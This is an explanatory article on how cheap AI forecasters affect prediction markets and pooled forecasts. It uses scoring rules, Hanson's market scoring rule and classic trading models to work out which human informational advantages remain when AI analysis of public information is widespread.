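# Human forecasting advantages, and the accuracy of markets and crowds, once AI forecasters are widespread

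## What a forecasting edge is, and how forecasts are combined

Forecasting means giving a probability to an event whose outcome anyone can check later, such as a bill passing by June or inflation exceeding 0.3% next month. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people enter probabilities and the site scores them once the outcome is known. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of $0.30 corresponds roughly to a probability of 30%. Investors make similar forecasts, less explicitly, when they decide what a share is worth.

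Until a few years ago, people supplied almost all the judgment behind answers to questions like these. Some now comes from AI forecasters, which are language models, usually with search tools and a fixed research procedure, that output probabilities for future events. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of several such systems from that of superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The top system on the institute's leaderboard, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material on each and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number.

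### An AI forecaster at work

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a small trial of a system built by the company FutureSearch. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project against respiratory infections, and Alexander asked the system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After two minutes, it had started three sub-agents (separate runs of the model, each with its own part of the research) and opened 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

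The explanation listed conditions that would all have to hold. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and a product was at least five to seven years away according to the project's own roadmap. Few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. The United States does not count colds well enough to show that they had halved, even if they had.

A second system, from the company Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording.

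Nobody can score these answers before 2040, and the two systems may have reached similar numbers because they read similar pages in a similar way, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The trial is better evidence about cost. Alexander estimates that a human team would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take several weeks to do the same job. In an interview that month, The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, said that a typical forecast costs a dollar or two.

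### Edge is relative to a reference

An edge is the amount by which a forecaster beats a stated reference, such as the market price or a crowd's pooled forecast. An accurate forecaster has no edge if the reference is at least as accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

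Suppose a market prices an event at 0.80, a forecaster also says 0.80, and the event happens. Both have a Brier score of (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04, so the forecaster has no edge over the market, even though the score looks excellent on its own. Anyone who relied on that forecast to buy the contract at $0.80 should have expected a loss equal to the trading fee.

A forecast of 0.90 would have scored 0.01, an edge of 0.03 over the market on this question. If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.81 against the market's 0.64, a shortfall of 0.17. Moving from 0.80 to 0.90 therefore improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 0.85, and it takes many questions to find out whether a forecaster who makes such moves is right to make them.

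The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards people the probability they put on the correct outcome. Under that rule, someone who correctly believes a die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by reporting 17% and 0.80 by reporting 5%.

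Metaculus publishes a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance, and a Peer score, which compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. The Peer scores on any question add up to zero. A participant could earn decent scores by copying the crowd's pooled forecast, so on many tournament questions Metaculus hides that forecast for an opening period.

How impressive an edge looks also depends on the reference it is measured against. Astral Codex Ten's follow-up post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a finding that prediction markets improved forecasts of film takings by only 6% over a model that already used the number of screens showing each film and the volume of Google searches for it. Together, those two inputs are good predictors of what a film will earn.

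### Where an edge can come from

Five things can give a forecaster an edge over a market or a crowd, and a person or program may have one without the others.

The most obvious forecasting edge is private information, meaning facts that are not public and that only one or a few people know, such as an unannounced merger. Public information is whatever anyone can obtain, even if they can't analyse it. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026) looks for signs of private information in 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, and finds that informed trading moves prices more in single-name markets than in broad-based ones. This fits the idea that a few insiders are likelier to know the answer when a question concerns a single name. However, the method infers knowledge from price movements, and a trader who had only reasoned better about public facts could move prices in much the same way.

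Interpreting public information well can improve forecasts more than having access to secret information. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that the tournaments' superforecaster teams were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. AI forecasters compete most directly with humans at interpreting public information. Schwarz estimates that more than 80% of the work of forecasting is research and reasoning about checkable facts in the present. Models still have trouble with the rest. Schwarz describes some that were asked whether a bill would pass and missed that the president needed it to save face before a conference.

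Forecasting faster than others is an advantage, even if the forecast is no better than theirs. Schwarz recalls a hedge fund that tried to judge, within five minutes of a drone strike or an oil embargo, whether the news would make the price of Bitcoin swing. The same judgment would have been useless ten minutes later.

Coverage matters because mispriced markets take time to find. According to Alexander, a skilled person may need several hours to find one and several more to model it, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He did not expect to repeat this, because the system had already made the easy profits and rivals with similar systems had arrived.

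Finally, a trader can get better prices without having a better forecast. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, describe a Kalshi market on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. A trader could buy Yes immediately at 32 cents, while the best standing bid for Yes was 28 cents. Under the fee rules that Kalshi applied up to that April, a trader who put the chance at 30% and accepted the 32-cent offer would expect to lose 2 cents a contract, plus a fee of about 1.5 cents. A trader with the same forecast who instead posted a bid at 29 cents would pay no fee and expect to gain 1 cent a contract if someone accepted it.

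Across Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, traders who posted offers lost 9.64% on average and traders who accepted them lost 31.46%. The better prices that traders got by posting offers may not explain the whole gap, because those who accepted offers also bought more of the contracts costing 10 cents or less, and buyers of those contracts lost over 60% of their money.

An offer that is still posted when news arrives attracts people who have seen the news, and whoever posted it can lose money to them. Traders call this loss adverse selection. It is a constant risk for market makers, the traders or programs that continuously offer to buy and sell.

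Trading profit is therefore poor evidence of forecasting skill. Schwarz, who sells AI forecasts, says the AI systems making money on Polymarket mostly do so by market making, arbitrage (exploiting prices that are inconsistent with each other) or trading on news before others do.

### Polls, order books and automated market makers

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to ask for probabilities and take the middle one, the median. If five people say 10%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, the median is 65%, but the one low answer lowers the mean to 56%. Metaculus's pooled forecast, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

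More elaborate polls also weight people by their track record and then push the result away from 50%. Atanasov and colleagues use the formula pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = 1.5 for teams of ordinary forecasters, which turns a pooled 70% into 78%. The usual justification is that each person holds only part of the evidence and so is a little too cautious. If they have all read the same documents, the adjustment just makes a shared opinion more extreme.

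A market combines forecasts through trades. Most large ones use an order book, a list of offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks). In an example from Polymarket's documentation, the highest offer to buy Yes is $0.34 and the lowest offer to sell it is $0.40. The site displays the midpoint, $0.37, as a probability of 37%, but traders can't necessarily get that price. Someone who wants to trade immediately pays $0.40 to buy or gets $0.34 to sell. A new market has no price until two people's offers match. For instance, one person offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No, and together they fund the $1 that one of them will collect. When few people trade, the book may be nearly empty and the price out of date.

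The economist Robin Hanson designed a remedy for thin markets. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, starts from a scoring rule and lets anyone replace the current forecast, on condition that the newcomer pays off the previous forecaster. In practice a program does this by quoting prices at all times. It keeps count of the Yes contracts and No contracts it has sold, q_yes and q_no, and computes a cost function:

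C = b · ln(e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b))

Each trader pays the amount by which the trade raises C. The current price of Yes is e^(q_yes/b) / (e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b)). The constant b sets how much money it takes to move the price.

In a new market with b = 250, Yes starts at $0.50 and C is 250 · ln 2 = $173.29. If a trader buys 100 Yes contracts, C rises to 250 · ln(e^0.4 + 1) = $228.25. The trader pays the difference, which is $54.97 after rounding, or about 55 cents per contract, and the price of Yes rises to $0.5987. Atanasov and colleagues, who ran play-money markets with this setting, give a slightly higher average of 55.02 cents, which matches charging for each contract at the price just after its purchase.

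If the event happens, the trader collects $100 and makes $45.03. This profit equals 250 · ln(0.5987/0.50), the improvement in the logarithmic score over the previous forecast. If the event does not happen, the trader loses the $54.97. The rule therefore pays only for edge over the previous price. Someone who agrees with that price has no reason to trade, while someone who believes the probability is 59.87% expects to make about $4.90 by moving the price there.

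A sponsor covers the program's losses, which in this market cannot exceed the initial $173.29, however many people trade. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) had already described the scheme's advantage, which is that it works as a market maker when many people trade and as a plain scoring rule when few do.

Atanasov and colleagues tested Hanson's rule by randomly assigning more than 1,300 people to a market that used it or to an order-book market. Over 147 questions, Hanson's rule produced more accurate prices, especially where trading was light. The following season, they compared markets using the rule with team polls on 136 questions. Their Brier scores add the squared errors for Yes and No, so they run from 0 to 2. Ordinary forecasters scored 0.203 in polls and 0.215 in markets, while superforecasters scored 0.156 in polls and 0.173 in markets. The differences between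 polls and markets were small enough to be due to chance. The differences between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters were much larger, even though the superforecaster groups were less than a third the size of the ordinary ones.

### Why pooling works, and when it fails

Pooling forecasts helps because it can combine what different people know, and because their different mistakes partly cancel. Suppose the best available estimate is 40%, and five people say 30% while five others say 50%. Their average is 40%, although each of them is off by ten points. If all ten had instead read the same misleading article and said 50%, the average would be ten points too high, and adding a thousand more readers of that article would not improve it.

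After a US export control took Anthropic's model Claude Fable out of use in 2026, Schwarz used 33 FutureSearch sub-forecasts to predict what would happen next. Nearly all of them assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners, but everyone regained it at the same time. Schwarz concedes that one event can't show whether the reasoning was bad or the outcome was just unlikely. All 33 forecasts also came from one company's system and one person's scenarios. Still, having many forecasts did not protect against an assumption that nearly all of them shared.

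People share errors too. Schwarz told the story in reply to an interviewer, Nathan Labenz, who had brought up the failed risk models of the American mortgage company Fannie Mae. Labenz asked what would protect linked forecasts against a hidden assumption, such as that house prices never fall nationwide. AI forecasters could make the problem larger, because thousands of users may consult the same few models. This is called monoculture, a state in which many participants rely on the same or similar models and so fail together.

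Markets have a defence against shared mistakes that medians lack, because a trader who notices the mistake can profit by betting against it. Correcting the price this way requires a trader who sees things differently and has enough money to move it. Cheap AI forecasts may make such traders rarer, or may increase the profit available to them.

What informational advantages do people still have when anyone can buy a competent analysis of public information for a few dollars? And do markets and pooled forecasts stay accurate when many participants rely on similar models?

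## What trading theory says about profits from shared and private information

Economists developed most of the relevant theory between 1980 and 1996, for human traders in stock markets. Two features of AI forecasters matter in these models: their analysis is cheap, and many traders get the same analysis.

### Why prices cannot contain everything

If a price already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would pay for research, because they could learn the same thing from the price. But if nobody did research, the price would contain no information, and research would become profitable again. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models an equilibrium between these extremes, in which the price reflects some of what research could reveal but not all of it.

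In the model, an asset pays θ + ε. Anyone can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high relative to the price. The others see only the price, but they know from experience how prices relate to payoffs. A high price suggests that θ is high, but it may only mean that the asset's supply is low, which they can't observe. This random supply is the model's noise. In later models, the noise comes from noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to information about the outcome and on average lose to people who have it.

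As more traders pay for the signal, their buying and selling ties the price more closely to θ. People who only read the price learn more from it, so paying gives less of an advantage. The process stops when the two groups are equally well off. If everyone has the same constant aversion to risk, a, and the random quantities follow normal distributions, that happens when

exp(2ac) = Var(value given price) / Var(value given signal)

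The right-hand side compares how uncertain the two groups remain. If money is measured in thousands of dollars and a = 1, a signal that costs $100 gives c = 0.1 and a ratio of exp(0.2) = 1.22, so price readers are left with 22% more variance than the traders who paid. If the signal costs $10, the difference is only 2%.

If θ and ε each have a variance of 1 and supply has a standard deviation of 0.1, 19% of traders buy the signal at c = 0.1 and 70% buy it at c = 0.01. Below about c = 0.005, everyone buys it, and the equation no longer applies because it describes a balance between buyers and non-buyers.

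In this model, adding noise leaves the price equally informative, as long as some traders remain uninformed. If the standard deviation of supply doubles to 0.2 at c = 0.1, the price becomes harder to read, so the signal is more worth paying for. The share of traders who buy it rises to 38%, which exactly offsets the added noise. With no noise at all, the model has no equilibrium, and the circular argument about research applies in full. Grossman and Stiglitz also show that trade nearly stops as information becomes very cheap, since traders who all know the same thing have little reason to trade.

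An AI forecast that anyone can buy for a dollar or two should therefore give its buyer almost no edge over the market price. The model does not cover facts that are not for sale. It also assumes that each trader is too small to move the price, which poorly describes someone who alone knows something important.

### One trader with a secret

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market in which one insider knows what an asset is worth. The insider and some noise traders submit orders at the same time, and a market maker sees only the net total. The market maker moves the price by λ for each unit of net buying, and competition keeps the market maker's average profit at zero.

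Say the asset is worth d more than people expected. An insider who buys x units pushes the price up by λx, and so expects a profit of (d − λx)x. The best order is x = d/(2λ), which on average moves the price halfway to the true value. Ordering more would give away too much in price. Given this behaviour, the market maker breaks even at λ = σ_v/(2σ_u), where σ_v is the standard deviation of the value and σ_u that of the noise traders' orders. The insider's expected profit is

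½ · σ_v · σ_u

so it is 0.5 when both are 1. The noise traders lose exactly that amount. They also hide the insider, because the market maker can't tell whose orders it is filling.

When there are many rounds of trading, Kyle's insider spreads the orders out, so the price reflects the private information only gradually. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, find that when several traders have the same information, they reveal most of it very rapidly, because anyone who waits lets the others trade first. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, the price reflects all of the information immediately.

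Competition between traders with the same private information reduces their combined profit even in a single round of trading. With the same numbers as above, N such traders make a combined profit of √N/(N + 1), which is 0.5 for one trader, 0.287 for ten and 0.099 for a hundred.

### Many AI traders and one informed person

Now suppose the asset's value is A + H, where A is what a good analysis of public information would reveal and H is a fact that only one person knows. A and H are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Each of N AI traders knows only A, the person knows only H, and the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1. There is one round of trading under Kyle's rules.

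If each of the other AI traders orders y, an AI trader that orders x has an expected profit of (A − λ(N − 1)y − λx)x. All N face the same problem, so each orders A/((N + 1)λ) and makes 1/((N + 1)²λ) on average. Only the person trades on H, so they order H/(2λ) and make 1/(4λ) on average.

Noise traders lose λ on average, because their own orders move the price against them. As the market maker breaks even, this loss must equal everyone else's profit:

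λ = N/((N + 1)²λ) + 1/(4λ), so λ² = N/(N + 1)² + ¼

| AI traders | λ, also the noise traders' loss | AI traders' total profit | Person's profit | Share of A in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.577 | 0.143 | 0.433 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.510 | 0.019 | 0.490 | 99% |

As the AI traders compete away their own profits, the person's profit goes up. The market maker has to recover its losses to informed traders from the noise traders. When the AI traders take less, it can break even with a smaller λ, so a given order moves the price less (traders call such a market deeper). The person can then place a larger order on the same private information without paying a worse price. The price reflects half of H in every row of the table.

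If one unit of profit is $10,000, each of 100 AI traders has an expected profit of $1.92. A forecast costs about that much, so any additional AI traders would lose money by joining.

Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2014) prove a general version of this result in *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments*. They call information "abundant" if many traders have it and "scarce" if only a few do. As the number of traders with the abundant information grows, the market comes to behave as if those traders were absent and the market maker had their information. In the example, the market maker would know A, and the person would be in the position of the insider in Kyle's model, with private information about H, and would make 0.5.

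### When the secret is partly public

Few secrets are as completely hidden as H is assumed to be. A shop manager may know that sales are strong, but an AI forecaster can estimate sales from job adverts, delivery times and online reviews. Suppose that very many AI traders can explain a share s of the variance of H in this way, and that the manager can also see their analysis. The manager's profit then falls from ½ to ½√(1 − s). The AI traders have to explain three quarters of the variance to halve the profit, and 99% of the variance to reduce the profit to 0.05.

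Experts can't profit from knowledge that adds nothing to what the market maker already knows. In one of Lambert and colleagues' examples, the market maker knows part of an asset's value exactly and a trader has only a noisy estimate of that part, so the trader does best not to trade. People whose advantage is reading public documents well would be in the same position if market makers used AI forecasters that read those documents at least as well.

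A trader with private information still gains a little by keeping up with the public analysis. In two further examples, a trader and a market maker each have a separate noisy estimate of the value. The trader makes 0.202 without seeing the market maker's estimate and 0.204 after seeing it, but would make 0.354 if the market maker had no estimate. Almost all of the lost profit is due to the market maker being better informed, and the trader can recover very little of it by reading the same material.

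A person's own trades can also reveal their secret. *Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009) describes a version of Kyle's model in which the insider must disclose each trade before the next round. Trading as before would reveal the whole secret after one round, so the insider adds random buying and selling to disguise it. The insider earns less than without disclosure.

### When AI traders share a mistake

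In the worked example, the AI traders are right about A. Suppose instead that they all relied on the same misleading document, so each sees the value plus the same error. A person who knows the error can profit by trading against it, even without knowing anything else about the value. Lambert and colleagues analyse this case with a single mistaken trader. When the value, the error and the noise traders' orders each have a variance of 1, the mistaken trader makes 0.381 on average and the person who knows the error makes 0.048.

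If their example is extended to more AI traders with the same error, the person's expected profit rises to 0.219 against ten of them and 0.317 against a hundred, and it approaches one third as more are added. Competition among the AI traders moves the price toward their shared signal, including its error, and only the person corrects that error. Knowing where the AI forecasters go wrong can therefore be worth nearly as much as knowing a fact about the outcome. But the person has to know the error in the particular case, because a general suspicion that AI forecasters make mistakes doesn't show which way to trade.

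Even a trader who earns a large profit by correcting the shared error removes only part of it. If nobody knows the error, the price can be no more accurate than the shared signal, which leaves a variance of 0.5 however many AI traders there are. If the AI traders instead form ten large groups with independent errors, Lambert and colleagues' theorem on large markets implies that the price comes to reflect all ten signals, and the remaining variance is 1/11, or about 0.09.

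*Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others* (Foster and Viswanathan, 1996) models many rounds of trading among rivals whose signals can have any degree of correlation. Traders learn about each other's signals from the flow of orders, so one who trades aggressively reveals more to competitors than to the market maker. According to Vives, rivals therefore delay trading on their signals, and prices reveal less during trading when the signals are less correlated. In a continuous-time version that Vives cites, prices after a certain date are less accurate with several competing informed traders than they would have been with only one.

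Traders with identical models therefore put what they know into the price quickly, but together they know less than traders with different models would.

### When noise traders leave

Every profit in the worked example is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. If that standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1, the person facing 100 AI traders makes 0.049 instead of 0.490 with the same private information. Some people who used to lose money on Kalshi by accepting posted offers may now ask an AI forecaster first and avoid those losses, which would leave less for anyone with private information to win.

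When there are fewer noise traders to hide behind, the person trades less, so the total order contains the same proportions of information and noise as before and the price stays as accurate. The price can become less accurate if the information costs something to get. Suppose that finding out H requires a trip that costs 0.1. The trip is worth making at a noise level of 1, but at 0.2 the expected profit is 0.098, so the person stays at home and the price reflects none of H. This loss happens all at once because a single person decides whether to make the trip. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model the change is more gradual, because many people can buy the same signal and the number who do so adjusts.

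### Wider spreads and closed markets

Kyle's market maker sees the total order before setting a price. On an order book, the market maker has to post prices first and then trade with whoever turns up. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) study this arrangement in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the event has a 50% chance. Of every 100 traders who arrive, 20 know the outcome and 80 buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, 60 of the 100 will buy; otherwise, 40 will. A buy order therefore raises the event's probability to 60%, so the market maker must charge 60 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, it can pay a seller at most 40 cents. The 20-cent gap between the two prices, called the spread, only covers the market maker's losses to informed traders, a problem known as adverse selection. If 10 of every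 100 traders knew the outcome, the spread would be 10 cents.

If uninformed people refuse to buy for more than 60 cents or sell for less than 40, this market can stay open with 20% informed traders but not with 30%. At 30%, the market maker would have to charge 65 cents, and the uninformed would leave. Every remaining buyer would know that the contract was worth $1, so trade would stop. Glosten and Milgrom point out that such a market stays closed until the informed traders leave or the information comes out some other way, because there are no trades to reveal it.

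Glosten and Milgrom call the informed traders "insiders", but say that these may simply be people who are very good at processing public information. Fast AI traders fit that description. In Glosten and Milgrom's market, each arrival trades at a price posted earlier, so more informed arrivals mean more losses for the market maker. In the worked example, AI traders instead made the market deeper, because in Kyle's model they send in their orders together and the market maker sets the price after seeing the total, which reflects their competition. A market maker that runs an equally good and equally fast AI forecaster has already put A into its posted prices and can lose only to holders of H. A market maker with a slower forecaster has to widen its spread, and holders of H pay the wider spread too.

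Glosten and Milgrom suggest that everyone could gain if the market maker accepted losses on some trades and recovered them on others. For example, an exchange might give the market maker some monopoly power in return for a limit on its spread. Trade would continue, and the information it revealed would let the spread narrow later.

### Why anyone trades at all

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, remove every reason to trade except private information. Their traders dislike risk, already hold the assets that suit them and agree on how to interpret evidence. Each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that they are all willing to make a trade, none of them can expect to gain from it.

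They illustrate the reasoning with an even-money bet on an event. A clue, numbered 1 to 5, bears on whether the event will happen. The first trader can tell only which of three groups the clue is in: 1–2, 3–4, or 5. The second trader's groups are 1, 2–3, and 4–5. The clue is 3. From what they know, the first trader thinks the event has a two-thirds chance of happening and the second thinks it has a one-third chance, so both want to bet.

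But the first trader would turn the bet down on seeing a 5, which makes the event unlikely. So if the second trader sees "4 or 5" and the first is willing to bet, the clue must be 4. The event is then 75% likely, and the second trader, who is betting against it, should refuse. The first trader, who has seen "3 or 4", can work this out too, and concludes from the second trader's willingness to bet that the clue is 3. The chances are then exactly even, so neither trader expects to gain, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline.

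In Milgrom and Stokey's model, the price can still change and reveal everyone's information without any trade, so nobody profits from having the information. The economics blog Uneasy Money objects that this implies private information is never valuable, which is obviously false, and that economists should have taken the theorem as a refutation of its assumptions about rational traders. The objection is fair if the theorem is meant to describe real markets, but the theorem is more useful for identifying why people trade in them. They must have some reason that the theorem rules out, such as a need to insure against a loss, a taste for gambling, overconfidence or disagreement about how to read the evidence. Traders who consult the same AI forecaster are less likely to disagree about the evidence, so there may be less trade of that kind.

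### Paying for information with a subsidy

A sponsor who wants a forecast can take the noise traders' place by funding a market that uses Hanson's market scoring rule. Traders then earn money by improving the price, even if no other trader loses money by trading badly.

In one example, a market uses Hanson's rule with b = 250 and opens at $0.50 for Yes. An AI trader with no private information concludes from public documents that the probability is 80% and moves the price there. It expects to make 250 · (0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5)) = $48.19. A person then learns something that raises the probability to 95%. That person moves the price from $0.80 to $0.95 and expects to make 250 · (0.95 · ln(0.95/0.8) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.2)) = $23.49. That expected profit does not depend on the number of noise traders.

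The sponsor has paid about $48 for an analysis that costs a dollar or two. It would do better to run an AI forecaster itself and open the market at $0.80. The person with the private fact would still expect to make $23.49, and the sponsor would save most of the $48. However, the most the sponsor could lose would rise from $173 to $402, which it would lose if traders drove the price to zero and the event did not occur. The sponsor could reduce b to limit this loss, but that would reduce the person's expected profit in proportion.

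Traders who each know part of the answer might withhold it or try to mislead each other. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) relies on a theorem by Michael Ostrovsky, which shows that rational traders under Hanson's rule will eventually bring all their information into the price, even if they act strategically, provided the contract is "separable". Roughly, a contract is separable if, whenever the price is uninformative, somebody's information gives them a reason to move it. The paper also describes field research by Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) on markets that used Hanson's rule. Only the informed traders, a small minority, earned the profits that the theory predicts for them, and markets that included them forecast better than markets without them.

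A subsidy has to cover the cost of finding new information, and the sponsor has to set it before knowing whether anyone has any to reveal. If nobody does, an opening price based on a good AI forecast at least keeps the sponsor from paying for information that is already public.

### What the models take as given

The traders in these models know how values, clues and orders are related, and they draw the correct conclusions from every price. Real traders have to learn those relationships from data, and how they learn can change the result. In *Equilibrium Information Aggregation Under Machine Learning*, Ellis, Piccione and Zhang (2026) model traders whose learning algorithm keeps only the strongest links between variables. If the price became almost perfectly accurate, the algorithm would link each trader's private clue to the price and drop the clue's link to the value. Traders would then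 stop using their clues, and the market could not balance supply and demand. The price must therefore leave some information out, even as noise vanishes, so people still have a reason to gather it. The result shows that the conclusions about rational traders are fragile, but it doesn't show what AI traders will do, because the algorithm is much simpler than a language model.

The values of the most important quantities are also assumptions. The worked example gives A and H the same variance, but the theory doesn't determine how much of the uncertainty about an election or a company's sales comes from facts that AI forecasters can't find. If H had a variance of 0.01, the person's profit against very many AI traders would be 0.05 instead of 0.5. The theory also can't determine how correlated AI forecasters' errors are, or how many noise traders will keep losing money once good forecasts cost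 a dollar or two.

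## What prices reveal when investors use AI

In the worked example, one person knew a fact H and the AI traders knew only the public analysis A. Many investors have both kinds of information. A fund manager who has spoken to a company's supplier can also run an AI forecaster on the company's accounts, and both sources help predict the same sales figure. Better analysis then affects how much the manager trades on what the supplier said.

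*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a market with this overlap. Suppose one investor visits a supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong, while another uses AI to find a subtle pattern in public reports. Both can trade at a profit and both move the price, but the first brings the market a new fact, while the second brings it a better analysis of facts that were already public.

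### Why better analysis weakens trading on private clues

In Shimao's model, an asset's payoff depends on an economic condition, θ, and on a shock that nobody can predict. Each investor has a private clue, equal to θ plus their own error. Everyone sees the same record of past prices, payouts and economic indicators, but some algorithms extract more from it than others. No investor is large enough to move the price alone. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random supply keeps the price from revealing θ exactly.

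When an investor's clue rises by one unit, they want to hold β/(γv) more units of the asset, where β is how much the clue changes their forecast of the payoff, v is the variance that remains in that forecast, and γ is their aversion to risk. A better algorithm leaves less for the clue to explain, so β falls and the investor responds less to the clue. But the algorithm also lowers v, which encourages the investor to take larger positions.

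P is the variance of θ that remains after the algorithm has used the public record and the price. If the other quantities in the model all equal 1, then β = P/(P + 1) and v = 1 + P/(P + 1). If a better algorithm cuts P from 1 to ¼, β falls from ½ to ⅕, while v falls only from 1.5 to 1.2. The investor's response to the clue halves, from ⅓ to ⅙ of a unit.

The lower risk doesn't make up for the lower β because even the best algorithm can't remove the unpredictable shock. Without that shock, v would shrink in proportion to β, and investors would trade on their clues as much as before.

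When investors trade less on their clues, random supply hides more of what they know. Subtracting all the public analysis from the price would leave θ plus noise, and Shimao calls the inverse of that noise's variance the precision of new information. In the main numerical example, 55% of investors switch from an algorithm that reads only the current economic indicators to one that also reads the three previous periods of prices, payouts and indicators. Precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when they first use it, then to 2.07 once everyone has retrained on the resulting prices. Overall, the variance of the noise rises from 0.40 to 0.48.

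The further loss from retraining comes from the 45% of investors who never upgraded. Precision falls to 1.99 if only they retrain, but stays about the same as before, at 2.27, if only the upgraders do. Prices now contain more of the upgraders' analysis, so the other investors learn to rely more on the price and less on their own clues.

Shimao's proof that precision falls requires each algorithm to always give the clue the same weight. In a counterexample, a better algorithm weights the clue differently after ordinary economic announcements than after unusually large ones. Its forecasts improve, and average precision rises by about 40% because investors respond more strongly to their clues after large announcements. An AI forecaster that reads a clue in context could plausibly vary its weight in this way, so the loss of new information is not inevitable.

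### The same price for two readers

Although the price contains less new information, it may still become more useful to some people. Write F for what a simple algorithm can extract from the public record and U for what an advanced one can extract, which includes everything in F. If I(θ; p | F) is the amount by which seeing the price p reduces uncertainty about θ for someone who already has F, then

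I(θ; p | F) = I(θ; p | U) + [I(θ; U | F) − I(θ; U | F, p)]

The first term on the right is the new information the price adds for someone who has already done the advanced analysis. The bracket is how much seeing the price reduces the benefit of doing that analysis. When the bracket is positive, people who could not do the analysis themselves can get some of it from the price.

In the example with 55% of investors upgrading, the quantities are as follows, in units based on natural logarithms:

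| | Before anyone upgrades | After upgrading and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| New information | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Public analysis shared through the price | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Total for someone with the simple algorithm | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Seeing the price now removes 62% of the remaining variance for someone with the simple algorithm, up from 51%. For someone with the advanced algorithm, it removes 27%, down from 30%. A single measure of price informativeness would not show both changes.

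The bracket can also be negative. Suppose a price is the sum of θ, the effect of a fund's announced selling, and noise. The announcement contains no information about θ, but someone who has read it can subtract the effect of the selling and learn more about θ from the price. In this case, public analysis makes the price more useful instead of replacing it.

### What an upgrade and a clue are worth

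Earlier research, including Dugast and Foucault's *Equilibrium data mining and data abundance* (2025), had already examined incentives to acquire and interpret information. Shimao adds that competing algorithms process the same public material and pass the results into a common price, which changes what the next upgrade is worth:

value of upgrade = (1/γ) · I(payoff; extra analysis | price, clue, simple analysis)

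The upgrade earns an investor money only through information they could not have learned from the price and their own clue. As the price reflects more of their rivals' analysis, the upgrade adds less of this information. In the example, the value of an upgrade to one more investor falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102 in the model's units of money.

The same formula also gives the value of the private clue. With the parameters of Shimao's example, a clue is worth 0.060 to an investor in the upgrading group before the upgrade and 0.031 afterwards. Investors in the other group have more accurate clues, whose value falls from 0.224 to 0.175 even though their algorithms have not changed.

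The private fact H, by contrast, became more valuable as the number of AI traders grew, because it was unrelated to the public record. Shimao's clues are more like the shop manager's knowledge of sales, which AI traders could partly estimate from public data.

### Markets of trained neural networks

These calculations assume that every algorithm makes the best forecast its inputs allow. Shimao also simulated markets in which neural networks learned from a limited amount of data. One group, again 55% of investors, used either a small network with 200 parameters or a larger one with 4,260. Shimao simulated nine markets, in which none, half or all of the group used the larger network and the networks were trained from three different starting points.

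After six rounds of retraining, Shimao froze the traders' networks and trained two outside observers on each market, one with a small network and one with a large one. Both observers forecast dividends better when they could see the price. As the share of traders using the large network rose from 0% to 100%, the improvement from seeing the price grew by 12.4% for the observer with the small network and shrank by 6.8% for the observer with the large one. The benefit of upgrading from the small network to the large one fell by 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119.

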